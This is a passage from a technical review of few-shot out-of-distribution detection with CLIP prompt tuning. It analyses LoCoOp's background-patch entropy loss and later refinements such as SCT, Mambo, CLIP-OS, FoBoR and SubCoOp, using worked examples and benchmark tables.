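Suppose the list contains only four classes, K is 1, and the training image shows a dog on a lawn. Two of its patches have the following probabilities:

| Patch | Dog | Cat | Lawn mower | Car | Rank of "dog" | Treated as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | object |
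| Grass | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | below 1 | background |

The added loss ignores the patch with the dog's head. The grass matches "lawn mower" best, so "dog" misses the cutoff and the patch becomes a surrogate outlier. Its entropy is

$$-0.7\ln 0.7-3\times 0.1\ln 0.1\approx 0.94\ \text{nats}.$$

The maximum entropy for four classes is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats, which requires a probability of 0.25 for each class. Training pushes the patch's entropy towards this maximum, so the probability of "lawn mower" falls and the probabilities of the other three classes rise. Reaching the maximum would lower the total loss by 0.25 × 0.45, or about 0.11.

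LoCoOp adds no trainable parameters to CoOp. Miyai and colleagues' published training commands use the same λ and K whether there is one image per class or sixteen. The background patches serve as outliers only during training. At test time, the detector scores images with ordinary MCM or GL-MCM, using the same amount of computation as CoOp.

### Results against CoOp

On the standard ImageNet benchmark with ViT-B/16, LoCoOp improved on CoOp under both scores:

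| Images per class, score | CoOp: FPR95 / AUROC (%) | LoCoOp: FPR95 / AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, MCM | 44.81 / 90.03 | 40.17 / 91.53 |
| 1, GL-MCM | 36.58 / 90.25 | 33.52 / 92.14 |
| 16, MCM | 36.83 / 91.93 | 33.98 / 92.69 |
| 16, GL-MCM | 30.67 / 91.82 | 28.66 / 93.52 |

LoCoOp lowers FPR95 by two to five points compared with CoOp, and the improvement is larger with one image per class. In that setting, LoCoOp also beats zero-shot CLIP by nearly three points with MCM and about two with GL-MCM. CoOp does not beat zero-shot CLIP there.

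Miyai and colleagues emphasize that LoCoOp needs only one image per class to beat both zero-shot and fully supervised detectors. This is true with GL-MCM, although zero-shot GL-MCM already beats the fully supervised detectors on FPR95. With MCM, one-shot LoCoOp does worse than the best fully supervised detector, which has an FPR95 of 37.93%.

LoCoOp also outperformed CoOp with ResNet-50 as the image encoder, so its benefit isn't limited to vision transformers. ResNet-50 is a useful check because its patches are coarser. It reduces an image's resolution by a factor of 32, compared with 16 for the vision transformer, so each patch covers four times the area and is more likely to contain both object and scenery.

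Li and colleagues later retrained both methods with ViT-B/16 and three random seeds, and scored them with GL-MCM:

| Images per class | CoOp: FPR95 / AUROC (%) | LoCoOp: FPR95 / AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.07 ± 1.37 / 89.80 ± 0.24 | 35.45 ± 2.16 / 90.98 ± 0.54 |
| 16 | 31.20 ± 0.37 / 91.54 ± 0.25 | 30.60 ± 1.58 / 92.73 ± 0.22 |

The improvement in AUROC remains above one point in both settings. The 16-shot improvement in FPR95 shrinks from 2.0 points to 0.6, which is less than half of LoCoOp's standard deviation. With one image per class, LoCoOp still beats CoOp by 3.6 points, but its FPR95 is practically the same as zero-shot GL-MCM's. The claim that one labelled image per class improves on zero-shot detection therefore looks fragile, at least for this score.

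LoCoOp improves on CoOp most on the two scene datasets, SUN and Places, which fits the idea that the added loss deals with scenery. In the original 16-shot results with GL-MCM, it lowers FPR95 from 28.48% to 23.44% on SUN and from 36.49% to 32.87% on Places. The improvement on Textures is less than one point, and LoCoOp does slightly worse than CoOp on iNaturalist. In Li and colleagues' runs, the largest gain is also on SUN, where FPR95 falls from 28.20% to 23.80%.

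### K, λ and other ways to select patches

The added loss uses fewer patches as K increases. At K = 0 every patch counts as background, including those that show the dog, so the loss discourages the model from recognising the dog there. At K = 1,000 no patch counts as background, and LoCoOp becomes CoOp. Miyai and colleagues still found a large benefit when K was high enough to leave only about one patch per image.

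A few patches are enough partly because the loss averages over the selected patches, so a single patch carries as much total weight as 150 would. A high K also keeps only the patches that match the correct class worst, which are the least likely to show any part of the object.

Miyai and colleagues compared the rank rule with two others. The first selects a patch as background if the correct class has a low probability. In the four-class example, a threshold at chance level (0.25) would lead to the same two decisions as the rank rule. With 1,000 classes, the two rules can differ greatly. If ten dog breeds share 99% of the probability on a patch of fur, the other 990 classes average about 0.00001 each, far below the chance level of 0.001. If the correct breed ranked eleventh, it would therefore fall below the threshold, and the fur would count as background. The rank rule with K = 200 would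 correctly keep the fur as part of the object. Changing the softmax temperature also changes the probabilities but not the ranks.

The other alternative, as printed in the paper, selects patches whose probabilities have low entropy. This rule ignores the label, so it can't distinguish a patch that clearly matches the correct class from one that clearly matches a wrong class. In the example, the dog's head has an entropy of 0.59 nats and the grass 0.94, so the rule would select the head before the grass.

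The weight λ sets the balance between classifying the images and making the class predictions for their background patches more uniform. At λ = 0, LoCoOp is again the same as CoOp. The entropy over 1,000 classes can't exceed ln 1,000 ≈ 6.91 nats, so at λ = 0.25 the added term can lower the loss by at most 1.73. For comparison, a classifier that gives every class equal probability has a cross-entropy of 6.91.

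Li and colleagues' work suggests that this balance should be set with some care. They kept LoCoOp's rank rule but gave each background patch its own weight, reasoning that grass that often appears with dogs should need stronger suppression than scenery that rarely does. They tried overall weights of 0.15, 0.2 and 0.25 for this term and reported that performance fell drastically outside the ranges they tested.

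With 16 images per class, Li and colleagues' patch weights alone lowered LoCoOp's FPR95 from 30.60% to 28.07%, but part of this gain may come from a weaker background term. Their formula gives every patch a weight between 0.5 and 1, based on its share of CLIP's attention. If these shares sum to one over an image with 150 background patches, the average weight can't exceed 0.51. With their overall weight of 0.2, the background term is then less than half as strong as in LoCoOp. Running plain LoCoOp with λ = 0.1 would show how much the individual weights contribute. Results were much worse when Li and colleagues derived the weights from gradients instead of attention, so the choice of weights can do harm.

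Training LoCoOp takes about 1.4 times as long as training CoOp. The image encoder already produces the patch features while processing the image, so the extra work is mainly comparing the patches with the texts. For ViT-B/16 and ImageNet, that means 196,000 similarities per training image in addition to the usual 1,000.

### Why equal matches can be enough

Miyai and colleagues describe their method as pushing background patches away from the class texts. Chen, Fang and Xue, in *Intra-Image Mining and Symmetric Maximum Concept Matching for Few Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that maximizing entropy doesn't do this. They are right mathematically, because a patch with a similarity of 0.05 to every class text has the same uniform probabilities as a patch with a similarity of 0.30 to every one. The added loss is the same for both, so it doesn't force the similarities to be low.

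For MCM this hardly matters, because the score depends only on differences between similarities. Equal similarities even help. Apart from the transformer's extra terms, the global feature is a weighted sum of the local features, so a patch that matches all classes equally adds the same amount to every class's similarity. That amount cancels in the softmax, and the result depends on the rest of the image.

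For example, suppose half of an image shows a dog's head and the other half shows grass, and the image's similarity to each text is the average of the two halves' similarities (this ignores the rescaling of the global feature to length 1). The head has a similarity of 0.30 to "dog" and 0.18 to "lawn mower", while the grass has 0.18 and 0.28. The whole image then has a similarity of 0.24 to "dog" and 0.23 to "lawn mower". If training changes both of the grass's similarities to 0.22, the image's similarities become 0.26 and 0.20, which makes it easier to accept as in-distribution. An image of an empty lawn becomes easier to reject as out-of-distribution, because its similarity to "lawn mower" is no longer 0.10 higher than its similarity to "dog".

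The objection is stronger for detectors that use the largest raw similarity as the score. Such a detector would easily accept an empty lawn as in-distribution if it matched every class text at 0.30. A method that explicitly pushes background patches away from the class texts needs something else for them to match, so Chen and colleagues train additional texts.

### Which class texts the loss moves

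The absorption argument says that "dog" has moved too close to grass, so a remedy should move "dog" away from it. The gradient of the added loss shows that LoCoOp often does the opposite with the grass in a dog photograph. For a single background patch, and with all vectors at length 1, the direction that lowers the loss fastest for the text embedding of class m is

$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{OOD}}}{\partial g_m}=-\frac{p_m\,(\log p_m+H(p))}{\tau}\,\bigl(f_i-\text{sim}(f_i,g_m)\,g_m\bigr).$$

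The sign depends on whether p_m is above or below exp(−H). Texts with a higher probability move away from the patch, and texts with a lower probability move towards it. For the grass patch in the four-class example, exp(−H) is 0.39. "Lawn mower" has a probability of 0.7, so it moves away with a weight of 0.41. "Dog", "cat" and "car" have a probability of 0.1 each, so they move towards the patch, each with a weight of 0.14.

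"Dog" moves towards the grass because of how the rank rule selects patches. When the correct class ranks below 200, at least 200 other classes are more probable, so its own probability is at most 1/201. The quantity exp(H) is roughly the number of classes that share the probability on the patch. Whenever exp(H) is below 201, the correct class's probability is below exp(−H), and the loss moves its text towards the scenery. The correct class can move away only if exp(H) is above 201. Its probability is then close to exp(−H) or below it, so any push away is weak.

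LoCoOp can still weaken a link between "dog" and grass, but mainly through photographs of other things on grass. If a photograph of a golf ball contains a patch of lawn that matches "dog" better than almost anything else, the loss moves "dog" away from that patch. ImageNet has plenty of classes that share the same surroundings, so many such corrections should occur. A list of classes that each have their own typical scenery would offer fewer. (As in CoOp, the shared context limits how far each text can follow these directions.)

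This suggests a different reason for LoCoOp's success on scenes than the one Miyai and colleagues give. When an image shows a scene that isn't on the class list, one of the listed classes usually matches it best, such as "lawn mower" for a lawn. LoCoOp reduces that class's lead over the others, whether or not CoOp's training caused that lead. The gradient shows that the loss favours this change, but not how much of the improvement comes from it. One could find out by measuring how the similarities of "dog" and "lawn mower" to patches of grass change during training.

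### The prompts select their own training patches

LoCoOp has no independent labels for object and background. It ranks the classes with the same prompts it is training, so its selection of background patches changes as the prompts change.

The rule misses the patches where absorption would be worst. If "dog" comes to match grass so well that it ranks among the top 200 classes for a grass patch, the rule counts that patch as part of the dog and exempts it from the added loss. CoOp's cross-entropy can then strengthen the link further, and the added loss no longer counteracts it in the dog photographs.

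Successful training also makes the selection less reliable. Once the texts match a patch of grass almost equally, tiny differences decide the ranking. If the order of the 1,000 classes became random, "dog" would land in the top 200 one time in five, and the patch would switch arbitrarily between object and background. This is probably a minor problem, because such a patch is already close to the equal match that the loss is meant to produce.

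The opposite mistake occurs when the prompts fail to recognise the object, since its patches may then count as background. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, criticise LoCoOp for using the same similarities both to select the patches and to train on them, and for using the same value of K for every image, regardless of how much background it contains. Their method, Mambo, learns a separate text for background to help select the patches.

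In Li and colleagues' runs with 16 images per class, Mambo had an FPR95 of 27.12%, compared with 30.60% for LoCoOp. With one image per class, the two were within half a percentage point of each other. Mambo also adjusts the number of patches for each image, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the separate background text. The results do suggest that better patch selection needs more than a handful of training images per class to help much.

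### The appeal to foreground-only classifiers

Miyai and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to remove background information from the texts. They cite Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, who analysed a simplified model with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. Each image consists of a foreground vector z and an environment vector e, both drawn from normal distributions whose means depend on the class:

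$$z\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\mu,\ \sigma^2 I),\qquad e\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The foreground contains what makes a waterbird a waterbird, for example, and the environment contains the water behind it. If the classes are equally common, the best classifier that uses only the foreground has

$$\log\frac{p(y=1)}{p(y=-1)}=\frac{2\,\mu\cdot z}{\sigma^2}.$$

Now suppose the detector receives an image of a boat on the water, and the boat's foreground vector is at right angles to μ. The dot product is then zero, and both classes get a probability of 0.5. This is the lowest confidence possible with two classes, so a threshold can easily reject the boat.

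A classifier that also uses the environment adds a term for the water to this sum. If the term equals 3, the probability of "waterbird" rises from 0.5 to 0.95, even though the image contains no bird. The paper's main theorem is that such inputs exist for any confidence level between 0 and 1.

In this model, a classifier ignores a patch when the patch matches all class texts equally, which is what LoCoOp's loss is meant to produce. The theory therefore supports the target that Miyai and colleagues chose, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that their training reaches it.

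The paper stresses that a foreground-only classifier is hard to obtain. Its main theorem is that, under certain conditions, a classifier that uses the environment can make fewer errors on the known classes than one that ignores it. Such a classifier can even look equally reliable in every environment seen in training. Minimizing cross-entropy on ID images can therefore favor keeping the environmental cue, and LoCoOp counteracts this only on the patches that its rank rule selects.

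The experiments in the same paper also show a limit. Ming, Yin and Li trained a ResNet-18 to tell waterbirds from landbirds, varying how often each kind appeared in front of its usual scenery, and then tested it on pictures of land and water without birds. When 90% of the birds appeared in their usual surroundings, FPR95 was 74.39%. When only half did, so that the scenery carried no information about the class, FPR95 was still 59.89%, meaning that the detector accepted more than half of the empty scenes as in-distribution. Both figures have standard deviations of more than 12 points over four runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

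### Scenery and the objects a detector meets later

The boat in the two-class model is easy to reject because its foreground has nothing in common with either bird. Many other unfamiliar objects resemble a known class. A wolf shares most of its visible features with a dog, so even a classifier that looked only at the foreground would match it closely to several dog breeds, and removing all mention of grass from the texts wouldn't prevent this.

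Background patches can't fill this gap, because they show what surrounds the known objects. In ImageNet photographs, this is often grass, sky, walls or water, which resemble the pictures in SUN and Places. Some patches also show incidental objects, such as a person next to a dog or a cup on a table. But they rarely show an unlisted animal or machine clearly. When they do, it may resemble a listed class other than the photograph's label, and the loss then weakens a legitimate match.

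If the patches work by making predictions less confident overall, the benefit could extend to objects that never appeared in the background. But lower confidence overall should also have helped on Textures, where LoCoOp's 16-shot FPR95 with MCM was 40.23%, about one point worse than CoOp's. Li and colleagues tested 16-shot LoCoOp on three collections of harder OOD images, including classes close to ImageNet's, and found that it accepted 57.50% of them as in-distribution.

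## When the chosen patches are not background

LoCoOp's rank rule relies on CLIP to recognise what a single patch shows, and MaskCLIP's rough segmentation maps suggest that CLIP often fails at this. If a patch shows part of the labelled object but CLIP ranks the correct class below 200, LoCoOp trains on that patch as if it were an outlier.

*Self-Calibrated Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) pointed out this fault and proposed a remedy, SCT. The paper shows ImageNet photographs with the selected patches in colour. The patches were selected using prompts that CoOp had trained on 16 images per class, and many of the patches lie on the object. The photographs are chosen examples, so they show that the error occurs but not how often.

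### What the error does to the prompts

Suppose a patch of a scarf shows only knitted wool and "scarf" ranks below 200th, so LoCoOp treats the patch as background. The gradient of LoCoOp's added loss implies that this error usually moves the "scarf" text slightly towards the patch, rather than away from it, and moves the best-matching texts, such as "cardigan", away.

This does harm in two ways. "Cardigan" loses its match with knitted wool, which is needed to recognise photographs of cardigans. The training loss also pushes this patch to match all 1,000 classes equally, although the patch should match "scarf" best. If the wool matches every class equally, it adds nothing to the lead of "scarf" over the other classes, and the detector may reject a photograph that it should accept.

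### Uncertain images and unreliable patches

Yu and colleagues argue that the error grows with the model's uncertainty about the whole image. They measure uncertainty by p, the probability the model assigns to the correct class, so a low p means high uncertainty. In their example pictures, more of the selected patches lie on the object when p is low. This makes sense because the model compares the whole image and its patches with the same class texts. If "scarf" matches the photograph poorly, it probably matches the patches of the scarf poorly too.

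They also ran a training experiment:

1. They trained a prompt with LoCoOp on four images per class.
2. They used it to compute p for 64 other images per class.
3. For each class, they put the images with the highest p in one group and those with the lowest p in another.
4. They trained LoCoOp separately on each group and tested both detectors on the ImageNet benchmark.

The detector trained on uncertain images had a clearly higher FPR95.

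This fits the explanation, but uncertain images differ from confident ones in other ways. A photograph with a low p may have a wrong label, show a tiny object or contain objects from several of the listed classes. Such images are also worse training examples for classification, so the cross-entropy loss could account for some or all of the difference. Training CoOp, which uses no patches, on the same two groups would separate the two causes. If its performance differed just as much between the groups, bad patches could not be the main problem.

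### SCT's two weights

SCT keeps LoCoOp's rank rule with K = 200 and changes how much each image contributes to the two parts of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SCT}}=(1-p)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoOp}}+\lambda\,p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OOD}}.$$

The formula applies to one image, and training averages it over the batch. Yu and colleagues set λ to 0.2 with 16 images per class and to 0.4 with one. For 16 images, the weights of an uncertain and a confident image are as follows:

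| | p = 0.2 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, −ln p | 1.61 | 0.105 |
| Weight on classification, 1 − p | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Weighted cross-entropy | 1.29 | 0.011 |
| Weight on the outlier term, λp | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Outlier weight divided by classification weight | 0.05 | 1.8 |

LoCoOp would give both images a classification weight of 1 and an outlier weight of 0.25. SCT uses the uncertain image almost entirely to improve classification and the confident image mainly as a source of outliers.

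SCT sets one weight per image, so within a photograph, correctly chosen patches get the same weight as wrongly chosen ones. If p is 0.2, real background counts as little as a misjudged piece of the scarf. If p is 0.9, object patches that the rank rule wrongly selects count almost fully.

Training also raises p for most of its images, which gradually shifts the emphasis from classification to outliers. Some of SCT's benefit could therefore come from this change over time rather than from the differences between images. Applying the same gradual shift to every image would test this.

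The weights have another side effect if the gradient passes through them, as it does in the paper's printed algorithm. The outlier loss is a negative entropy, so once it is multiplied by p, raising p lowers the total loss. For an average patch entropy of 2 nats and p = 0.5, this strengthens the first term's push towards confident classification by about a quarter, even if all the selected patches are correct.

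### A large change in FPR95 and a small one in AUROC

Yu and colleagues compared SCT with their own runs of LoCoOp on the standard ImageNet benchmark, using ViT-B/16 and the GL-MCM score:

| Images per class | LoCoOp: FPR95 / AUROC (%) | SCT: FPR95 / AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.94 / 91.75 | 31.09 / 92.04 |
| 2 | 30.28 / 92.91 | 28.08 / 92.95 |
| 4 | 29.42 / 93.04 | 27.93 / 92.98 |
| 16 | 29.47 / 93.10 | 26.47 / 93.37 |

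With 16 images per class, SCT's FPR95 is three points lower than LoCoOp's, a difference several times the standard deviation of either method. Its AUROC is only 0.27 points higher. SCT takes the same time per training step as LoCoOp, and its ID accuracy is slightly higher (71.77% compared with 71.43%).

Yu and colleagues point out that AUROC has less room to improve, but this explains only part of why it improves less than FPR95. The FPR95 gain removes about 10% of the remaining errors, while the AUROC gain removes about 4% of the distance to 100%. On iNaturalist, FPR95 improves from 17.58% to 13.94%, but AUROC worsens from 96.30% to 95.86%.

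A likely reason is that SCT mostly helps near the threshold. The weight 1 − p concentrates classification training on hard images. If the hardest ID images score a little higher, the threshold can rise and exclude more OOD images, even if the overall ranking barely changes.

Other groups later confirmed part of the improvement. Cai and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Sayem and Ibrahim (*Prompt Optimization Meets Subspace Representation Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2025) all retrained LoCoOp and SCT with 16 images per class. SCT's FPR95 was lower each time, but by 1.2 to 1.8 points instead of three. Its AUROC was slightly lower than LoCoOp's in two comparisons and practically equal in the third.

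Neither Cai and colleagues nor Li and colleagues reproduced SCT's original one-shot improvement of nearly four points. SCT's FPR95 was 1.3 points worse than LoCoOp's in Cai's runs and 3.2 points worse in Li's. These differences are too small to show that SCT does harm, because the standard deviations were between two and five points.

### Each weight on its own

Yu and colleagues also trained with only one of the two weights:

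| Weights used | 1 image: FPR95 / AUROC (%) | 16 images: FPR95 / AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (LoCoOp) | 34.94 / 91.75 | 29.47 / 93.10 |
| Only 1 − p on classification | 31.14 / 92.35 | 29.30 / 92.66 |
| Only p on the outlier term | 31.90 / 91.74 | 28.94 / 92.62 |
| Both | 31.09 / 92.04 | 26.47 / 93.37 |

With 16 images per class, using either weight alone lowers FPR95 by about half a point or less and worsens AUROC by almost half a point. The three-point gain requires both weights. Yu and colleagues use this result to distinguish SCT from focal loss, an existing technique that also gives easy examples less weight in classification. Focal loss corresponds roughly to the row with 1 − p alone.

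The one-shot results are harder to reconcile with the explanation. The weight 1 − p does not change the outlier term, so a misjudged patch from an uncertain image counts as much as it does in LoCoOp. Used alone, this weight lowers FPR95 by 3.8 points, compared with 3.85 for the full SCT method, and gives a better AUROC. Most of the reported one-shot improvement therefore does not require reducing the influence of suspicious patches.

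The exact form of the weights matters little. When Yu and colleagues replaced the linear weights 1 − p and p with power, logarithmic and trigonometric functions that likewise decrease and increase with p, respectively, the 16-shot FPR95 stayed between 27.06% and 27.34%.

### Corrections to the patches, their weights and the loss

SCT reduces the outlier term for doubtful images but does not improve the patches. Two other methods change which patches count as background: Cai and colleagues' Mambo, and CLIP-OS, from *CLIP-Driven Outliers Synthesis for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024). Li and colleagues' FoBoR, short for Foreground and Background Refinement, keeps the selected patches but weights each one individually. Sayem and Ibrahim's SubCoOp also keeps the selection but adds a new kind of loss.

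Mambo and SubCoOp both include SCT's two weights, and Li and colleagues tested FoBoR on top of SCT as well as LoCoOp. SCT is therefore the fairest baseline for all three. The following 16-shot results compare each method with LoCoOp and SCT as retrained in the same paper:

| New method | LoCoOp: FPR95 / AUROC (%) | SCT: FPR95 / AUROC (%) | New method: FPR95 / AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mambo | 29.01 / 93.26 | 27.78 / 92.82 | 25.31 / 93.68 |
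| FoBoR added to SCT | 30.60 / 92.73 | 29.25 / 92.44 | 27.31 / 93.34 |
| SubCoOp | 30.02 / 93.14 | 28.23 / 93.16 | 25.47 / 94.07 |

Each lowers SCT's FPR95 by two to three points and raises its AUROC by almost one point. CLIP-OS is not in the table because its evaluation used other datasets and only one or two images per class.

### Mambo: a learned text for background

Mambo learns a second prompt that consists of 64 trainable vectors and no class name. The text encoder turns this background prompt into a text embedding g_b. For each patch, Mambo computes the similarity to this embedding and then adjusts it:

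$$s_i=\text{sim}(f_i,g_b)\,\bigl[(1-p)+p\,\Delta_i\bigr].$$

Δ_i depends on how well the patch matches the correct class compared with the other patches of the same image. It is 0 for the best match and 1 for the worst. Suppose two patches both have a similarity of 0.25 to the background text, but the first is the image's best match for "scarf" and the second is its worst. At p = 0.9, their adjusted values are 0.025 and 0.25. At p = 0.2, they are 0.20 and 0.25. The gap is smaller because Mambo relies less on the class text when the model is uncertain.

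This comparison avoids one weakness of the rank rule. A patch of scarf can match 200 other classes better than it matches "scarf" and still match "scarf" better than the rest of the photograph does. LoCoOp would count that patch as background, but Mambo would give it a low background value if p is high.

The patches with high adjusted values become surrogate outliers:

$$J=\{\,i:\ s_i>\bar{s}-\alpha\,(2p-1)\,\sigma_s\,\},\qquad \alpha=1,$$

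where s̄ and σ_s are the mean and standard deviation of the values within the image. At p = 0.9, the cutoff lies 0.8 standard deviations below the mean, and at p = 0.2 it lies 0.6 above. If the values followed a normal distribution, Mambo would select about 155 of the 196 patches in the first image and 54 in the second. Real values may cluster differently, but a confident photograph always supplies more outliers. This seems risky for ImageNet, where the object often fills much of the frame.

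The printed loss does not show how the background prompt is trained. The loss is the same as SCT's, and the background text affects it only through the choice of patches. A hard cutoff passes no gradient back to the text, so some further step must train the prompt.

Cai and colleagues tested the parts of Mambo with 16 images per class:

| Version | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Background prompt only | 27.55 ± 0.89 | 92.99 ± 0.14 |
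| With the Δ adjustment | 27.06 ± 0.70 | 93.22 ± 0.13 |
| With the adaptive cutoff | 27.44 ± 0.80 | 93.17 ± 0.15 |
| With both | 25.31 ± 0.30 | 93.68 ± 0.20 |

The background prompt alone has almost the same FPR95 as SCT in the same paper (27.78%), so the new text doesn't seem to select more useful patches. The two additions have a considerable effect only when combined, as with SCT's weights.

Mambo also changes the test-time score. It averages the ten best patch scores instead of taking only the best one, and includes the background text in the softmax for each patch. Cai and colleagues report that this score works better for Mambo than MCM or GL-MCM, so some of Mambo's advantage over LoCoOp comes from the new score.

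Mambo's larger number of trainable vectors explains only part of its advantage over LoCoOp. When Cai and colleagues shortened both of Mambo's prompts to eight vectors to match LoCoOp's parameter count, Mambo's FPR95 was 26.46%. The paper describes Mambo as the best method overall, but at 16 shots it was slightly behind Local-Prompt, which learns separate texts for image regions and had an FPR95 of 24.88%.

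### CLIP-OS: a different map of the object

Like Cai and colleagues, Sun and colleagues object to LoCoOp's fixed K. They also cite CLIP Surgery, earlier work on explaining CLIP's predictions, which found that CLIP's maps can be reversed, with background patches matching the correct class better than the object does. CLIP Surgery attributes this mainly to the queries and keys in the attention layer.

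CLIP-OS therefore compares the patches' values with one another:

$$\text{softmax}(c\,VV^{\top})\,V,$$

where V contains one value vector per patch and c is a constant. Each patch takes a weighted average over the patches whose values resemble its own. Before this step, CLIP-OS also adds a tenth of the average over the surrounding 3 × 3 block to each value, so that a patch of wool carries some information about the rest of the scarf.

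The similarity of each resulting patch feature to the correct class gives a map S. A patch counts as part of the object if

$$S_i+0.1\,(S_i-S_i^{\text{CLIP}})>0.5,$$

where S^CLIP is CLIP's original map. The second term uses the reversal to settle doubtful cases. A patch with S = 0.48 passes if its original value is 0.20, because the left side is then 0.508. If its original value is 0.70, the left side is 0.458 and the patch counts as background. (CLIP's raw similarities rarely come near 0.5, so the maps presumably need rescaling first.)

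CLIP-OS also uses the object patches to make outliers. It mixes features from two different classes, such as a dog and a car, into a combination that belongs to neither. It trains these mixtures and the background patches to match an additional text for "unknown":

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OOD}}=-\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(f_o,g_{M+1})/\tau)}{\sum_{m=1}^{M+1}\exp(\text{sim}(f_o,g_m)/\tau)}.$$

Here f_o is the feature of an outlier and g_{M+1} is the embedding of the "unknown" text. Sun and colleagues prefer this to LoCoOp's approach of matching outliers equally to every class, because an unlisted animal resembles some classes more than others. An unlisted cat, for example, is closer to a dog than to a bird.

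With one image per class, CLIP-OS achieved an average AUROC of 78.24% on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, compared with 74.77% for LoCoOp. The average rose from 93.26% with LoCoOp to 95.16% with CLIP-OS on the ten-class CIFAR-10, and from 85.21% to 86.73% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Sun and colleagues don't report FPR95.

The ablation on CIFAR-100 attributes most of this improvement to the outliers and the loss:

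| Version | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Full CLIP-OS | 78.24 |
| Without separating object and background | 76.93 |
| With LoCoOp's rank rule instead of the new map | 76.59 |
| Without mixed-class outliers | 74.12 |
| With entropy instead of the "unknown" text | 73.40 |

The new map adds 1.3 points over not separating the image, although the paper's text reports a 3.5% loss from removing it. The mixed-class outliers and the "unknown" text each add more than four points. LoCoOp's rank rule does slightly worse than no separation, which supports the criticism of the rule.

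However, CIFAR-100 is an odd dataset for testing patch selection because its images are only 32 by 32 pixels. Each cell of CLIP's 14 by 14 grid therefore covers just over two pixels in each direction.

### FoBoR: a weight for every patch

Li and colleagues' patch weights enter LoCoOp's loss as follows:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OOD}}=-\frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{i\in J}w_i\,H(p_i),\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-5\,p\,r_i)}.$$

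Here r_i is the patch's share of the attention between the background patches and CLIP's whole-image vector, and p is again the probability of the correct class for the whole image.

The weights differ little unless the attention is very uneven. Even at p = 1, a patch would need a fifth of the image's total attention to reach a weight of 0.73. This makes FoBoR poorly suited to correcting bad selections. An object patch mistaken for background always keeps at least half of its influence, and it could receive more weight than the real background because the whole-image vector may be closely linked to the object.

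FoBoR's second component deals with the patches that the rank rule leaves to the object. Li and colleagues give the example of a husky's ear, which looks much like a wolf's. For each image, FoBoR picks the two classes most easily confused with the correct one and the three object patches that match them best. It then adds

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}}=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\bigl[p_i(y)\log p_i(y)+p_i(c)\log p_i(c)\bigr],$$

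where y is the correct class, c runs over the two confusable classes and i over the three patches. If an ear has a probability of 0.7 for "husky" and 0.3 for "wolf", the loss pushes both towards 0.5, so that the classifier has to rely on other parts of the dog.

FoBoR thus deliberately trains some object patches to be uninformative, which is close to what SCT treats as a fault, but FoBoR equalises only two classes at a time instead of all 1,000. With 16 images per class, this component alone lowered LoCoOp's FPR95 from 30.60% to 30.07%. This change is smaller than the standard deviation, so evening out a few object patches seems to do no harm.

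The background weights account for nearly all of the gain. Adding the second component left FPR95 almost unchanged (28.07% to 28.16%) and raised AUROC slightly, from 93.02% to 93.22%.

FoBoR also lowered FPR95 from 27.12% to 26.02% for Mambo and from 27.31% to 26.11% for FA, which uses no background patches of its own. Both drops are smaller than the larger of the two standard deviations.

### SubCoOp: a loss on the context vectors

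LoCoOp trains the context vectors only through the text embeddings they produce. SubCoOp also compares the context vectors directly with the patches. If W is the matrix whose columns are the 16 context vectors, then

$$P=W(W^{\top}W)^{-1}W^{\top}$$

projects a vector onto the subspace they span, meaning all the vectors that one can form by adding and scaling them. Sayem and Ibrahim add two losses:

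$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}=\sum_{i\notin J}\frac{\|f_i-Pf_i\|}{\|f_i\|},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i\in J}\frac{\|Pf_i\|}{\|f_i\|}.$$

The first loss is small when the object patches lie within the subspace, and the second is small when the background patches are at right angles to it. As a two-dimensional example, suppose a single context vector points along the first axis and a patch has the feature (0.6, 0.8). The part inside the subspace has length 0.6 and the part outside has length 0.8, so the loss is 0.8 if the patch belongs to the object and 0.6 if it is background. The image features are frozen, so training can lower these losses only by changing the directions of the context vectors.

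It is not obvious why this should help. The context vectors are inputs to the text encoder, while the patch features lie in the space of its outputs. Both have 512 numbers, but CLIP's pre-training never compared them. A unit vector projected onto a random 16-dimensional subspace would keep only about 0.18 of its length, and 16 directions can't describe 1,000 classes separately. At most, the losses can capture what object patches have in common across classes. The context vectors must also pass through the text encoder before they affect the detection score.

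Even so, Sayem and Ibrahim found that the two losses improved every method they added them to:

| Method, 16 images per class | Without: FPR95 / AUROC (%) | With: FPR95 / AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 30.92 / 91.58 | 28.81 / 93.59 |
| LoCoOp | 30.02 / 93.14 | 27.72 / 93.51 |
| SCT (giving SubCoOp) | 28.23 / 93.16 | 25.47 / 94.07 |
| OSPCoOp, which makes outliers by inpainting | 25.54 / 94.53 | 24.66 / 94.62 |

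The FPR95 standard deviations range from one to just over two points, so the gains of two to three points are suggestive, while OSPCoOp's gain is within the noise. AUROC improves most clearly for CoOp. With the two new losses, CoOp does slightly better than ordinary LoCoOp, which suggests that background patches can be useful without LoCoOp's entropy loss.

SubCoOp takes both groups of patches from LoCoOp's rank rule, so it doesn't correct the selection. A scarf patch misjudged as background now does harm in two ways. It is left out of the loss that draws object patches into the subspace, and it is included in the loss that pushes background patches out.

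### Pictures instead of masks

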